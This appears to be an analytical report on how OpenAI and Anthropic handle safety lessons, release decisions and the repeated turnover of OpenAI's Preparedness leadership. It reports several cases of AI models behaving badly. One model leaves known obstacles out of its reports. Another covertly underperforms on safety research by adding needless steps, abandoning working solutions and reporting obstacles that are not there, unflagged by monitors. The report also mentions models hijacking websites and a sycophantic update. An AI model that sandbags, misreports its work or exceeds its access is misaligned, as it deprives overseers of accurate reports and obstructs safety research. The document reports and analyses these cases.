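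OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. It did about as well as GPT-6 on most tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. But it was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to a passage from OpenAI's safety report that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Poor reporting to users was one of Jain's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better at this than GPT-6.1, but it was worse than GPT-6, which customers already had.

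OpenAI would also like to make such checks routine during training. On 28 September, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced training runs. This would give someone a regular occasion to ask whether earlier lessons had led to changes. OpenAI was still working on the framework setting out the practice.

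### The report on covert underperformance

On 20 August, some OpenAI researchers who use the company's models in their work noticed that Astra was behaving oddly on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by AI models, then progressed rapidly after switching to a different model. These details come from *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a summary by the Chinese site IT之家 of a report that OpenAI published on 4 November.

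The people doing the work found this problem, as nurses found the missing linen. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misbehaviour, and in most of the sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

To test the researchers' suspicion, OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An older model did about equally well on both.

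The gap of six percentage points shrank to five when the analysts excluded open refusals, and to 0.75 when they excluded every session in which the model's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. The simplest explanation OpenAI offers is excessive caution, and telling the model to be careful did widen the gap by half. The company found no evidence of a deliberate strategy to obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that the written reasoning did not reveal.

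The gap had grown from almost nothing during one stage of training. OpenAI identified a scoring system and a set of training data that might have contributed, but could not establish that either was the cause. In November it was developing new tests and monitors for the problem and still investigating the training. By the standard used here, this is a lesson identified, because although the analysis is thorough, the cause is unknown and the main changes were still to come.

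OpenAI released Astra two weeks after staff first noticed the behaviour. At that point the evidence may have been no more than a few complaints from colleagues, which would be a weak reason to delay a release. The complaints may also not have reached the people who approved the launch. The published accounts do not settle this, and the sycophancy episode raised the same question about informal warnings.

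### OpenAI's Preparedness leaders

OpenAI did have a team that might have collected warnings of this kind. Its Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and worked on ways to contain them. Aleksander Mądry led it when Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (December 2023) described its plans.

OpenAI moved Mądry to other work in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, but had left the role by April 2025 to work on healthcare applications. By that time, OpenAI had spread the preparedness work over several teams and put governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the company had not publicly announced either man's change of role. One former employee told the newsletter that they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether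 it had kept the promise or who was working on it.

Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team in February 2026. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and Scandinaro moved to work on AI that improves itself. None of the team's three heads appears to have held the post for a full year. The director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme serves for at least eight years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lessons programme began to fade when its managers changed as often as the heads of Preparedness did.

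OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. TNW's article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), also relays the Financial Times's report that senior staff in existing teams now handled the separate risks. OpenAI and the newspaper therefore agree on much of the arrangement but disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued the denial.

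### One central team or owners inside technical teams

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as a way to integrate safety more deeply with research and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Advocates of line ownership would point out that specialists who work beside the engineers hear about problems early, and that colleagues can send warnings to a central team and then forget about them.

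A central team, however, can compare problems that separate specialists see only in part, and it has less to gain from a particular product's release. It also lets outsiders know whom to ask when something goes wrong. TNW complained that responsibility at OpenAI now lay instead with senior people the company had not named.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports both views. A team close to the models noticed the early signs, as advocates of embedded specialists would expect. But the finding did not reach the people who needed it, a failure that a central team should prevent. OpenAI still had its Preparedness team in May and early July, yet the company's account does not mention the team making the connection. The team may never have heard about the May observation, or it may have seen its job as measuring what models could do and left incidents to the security staff. A central team should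 be responsible for looking for such connections, and colleagues should be required to report their observations to it.

Anthropic's freeze combined the two methods. Combining them works for a problem that managers have already recognised, but it did not help with the suppliers' tests, which nobody had put on the list.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, Jain is now best placed to connect the separate risks. The arrangement could work as well as a central team if the head of safety has time to compare the specialists' findings and can stop other departments' work. But it depends heavily on one post, whose previous holder, Johannes Heidecke, left in July.

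### Who made the decisions and who wrote the record

Companies often write "we" when describing a difficult decision, which makes it hard to tell who had the power to make it. Anthropic says its security team directed the company-wide effort, but does not say who approved the transfer of 150 engineers or ordered the freeze on training environments. Neither its July nor its August account mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees resources for safety under the company's policy, so it is unclear how involved the officer was.

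OpenAI's written rules are clearer about releases, which they leave to the chief executive or a delegate. Jain publicly explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1, but that doesn't show whether Jain made it, recommended it or was chosen to present it. OpenAI has not said who made that decision or who decided to launch the sycophantic update, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety specialist overruled a commercial manager or everyone agreed.

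The companies also wrote most of the evidence. They have admitted to embarrassing mistakes, and Anthropic publicly corrected its own explanation, so the accounts are more than advertising. But after an incident, a company has good reasons to stress how much it has changed, and it chooses which incidents to describe. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's models had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and that the company had decided not to disclose this until the news agency made it public.

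Even a cooperative company can limit what outsiders report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR had wide access for its November assessment of Anthropic's research but could not publish more detailed estimates because of the company's redactions. Anthropic considered the redacted information commercially sensitive and thought it might help others speed up AI development.

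Disclosing who received a warning is much less likely to help a competitor. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had detected and responded to the early signs of the Hugging Face incident. It has not said whether the team told anyone in late May or, if so, whom.
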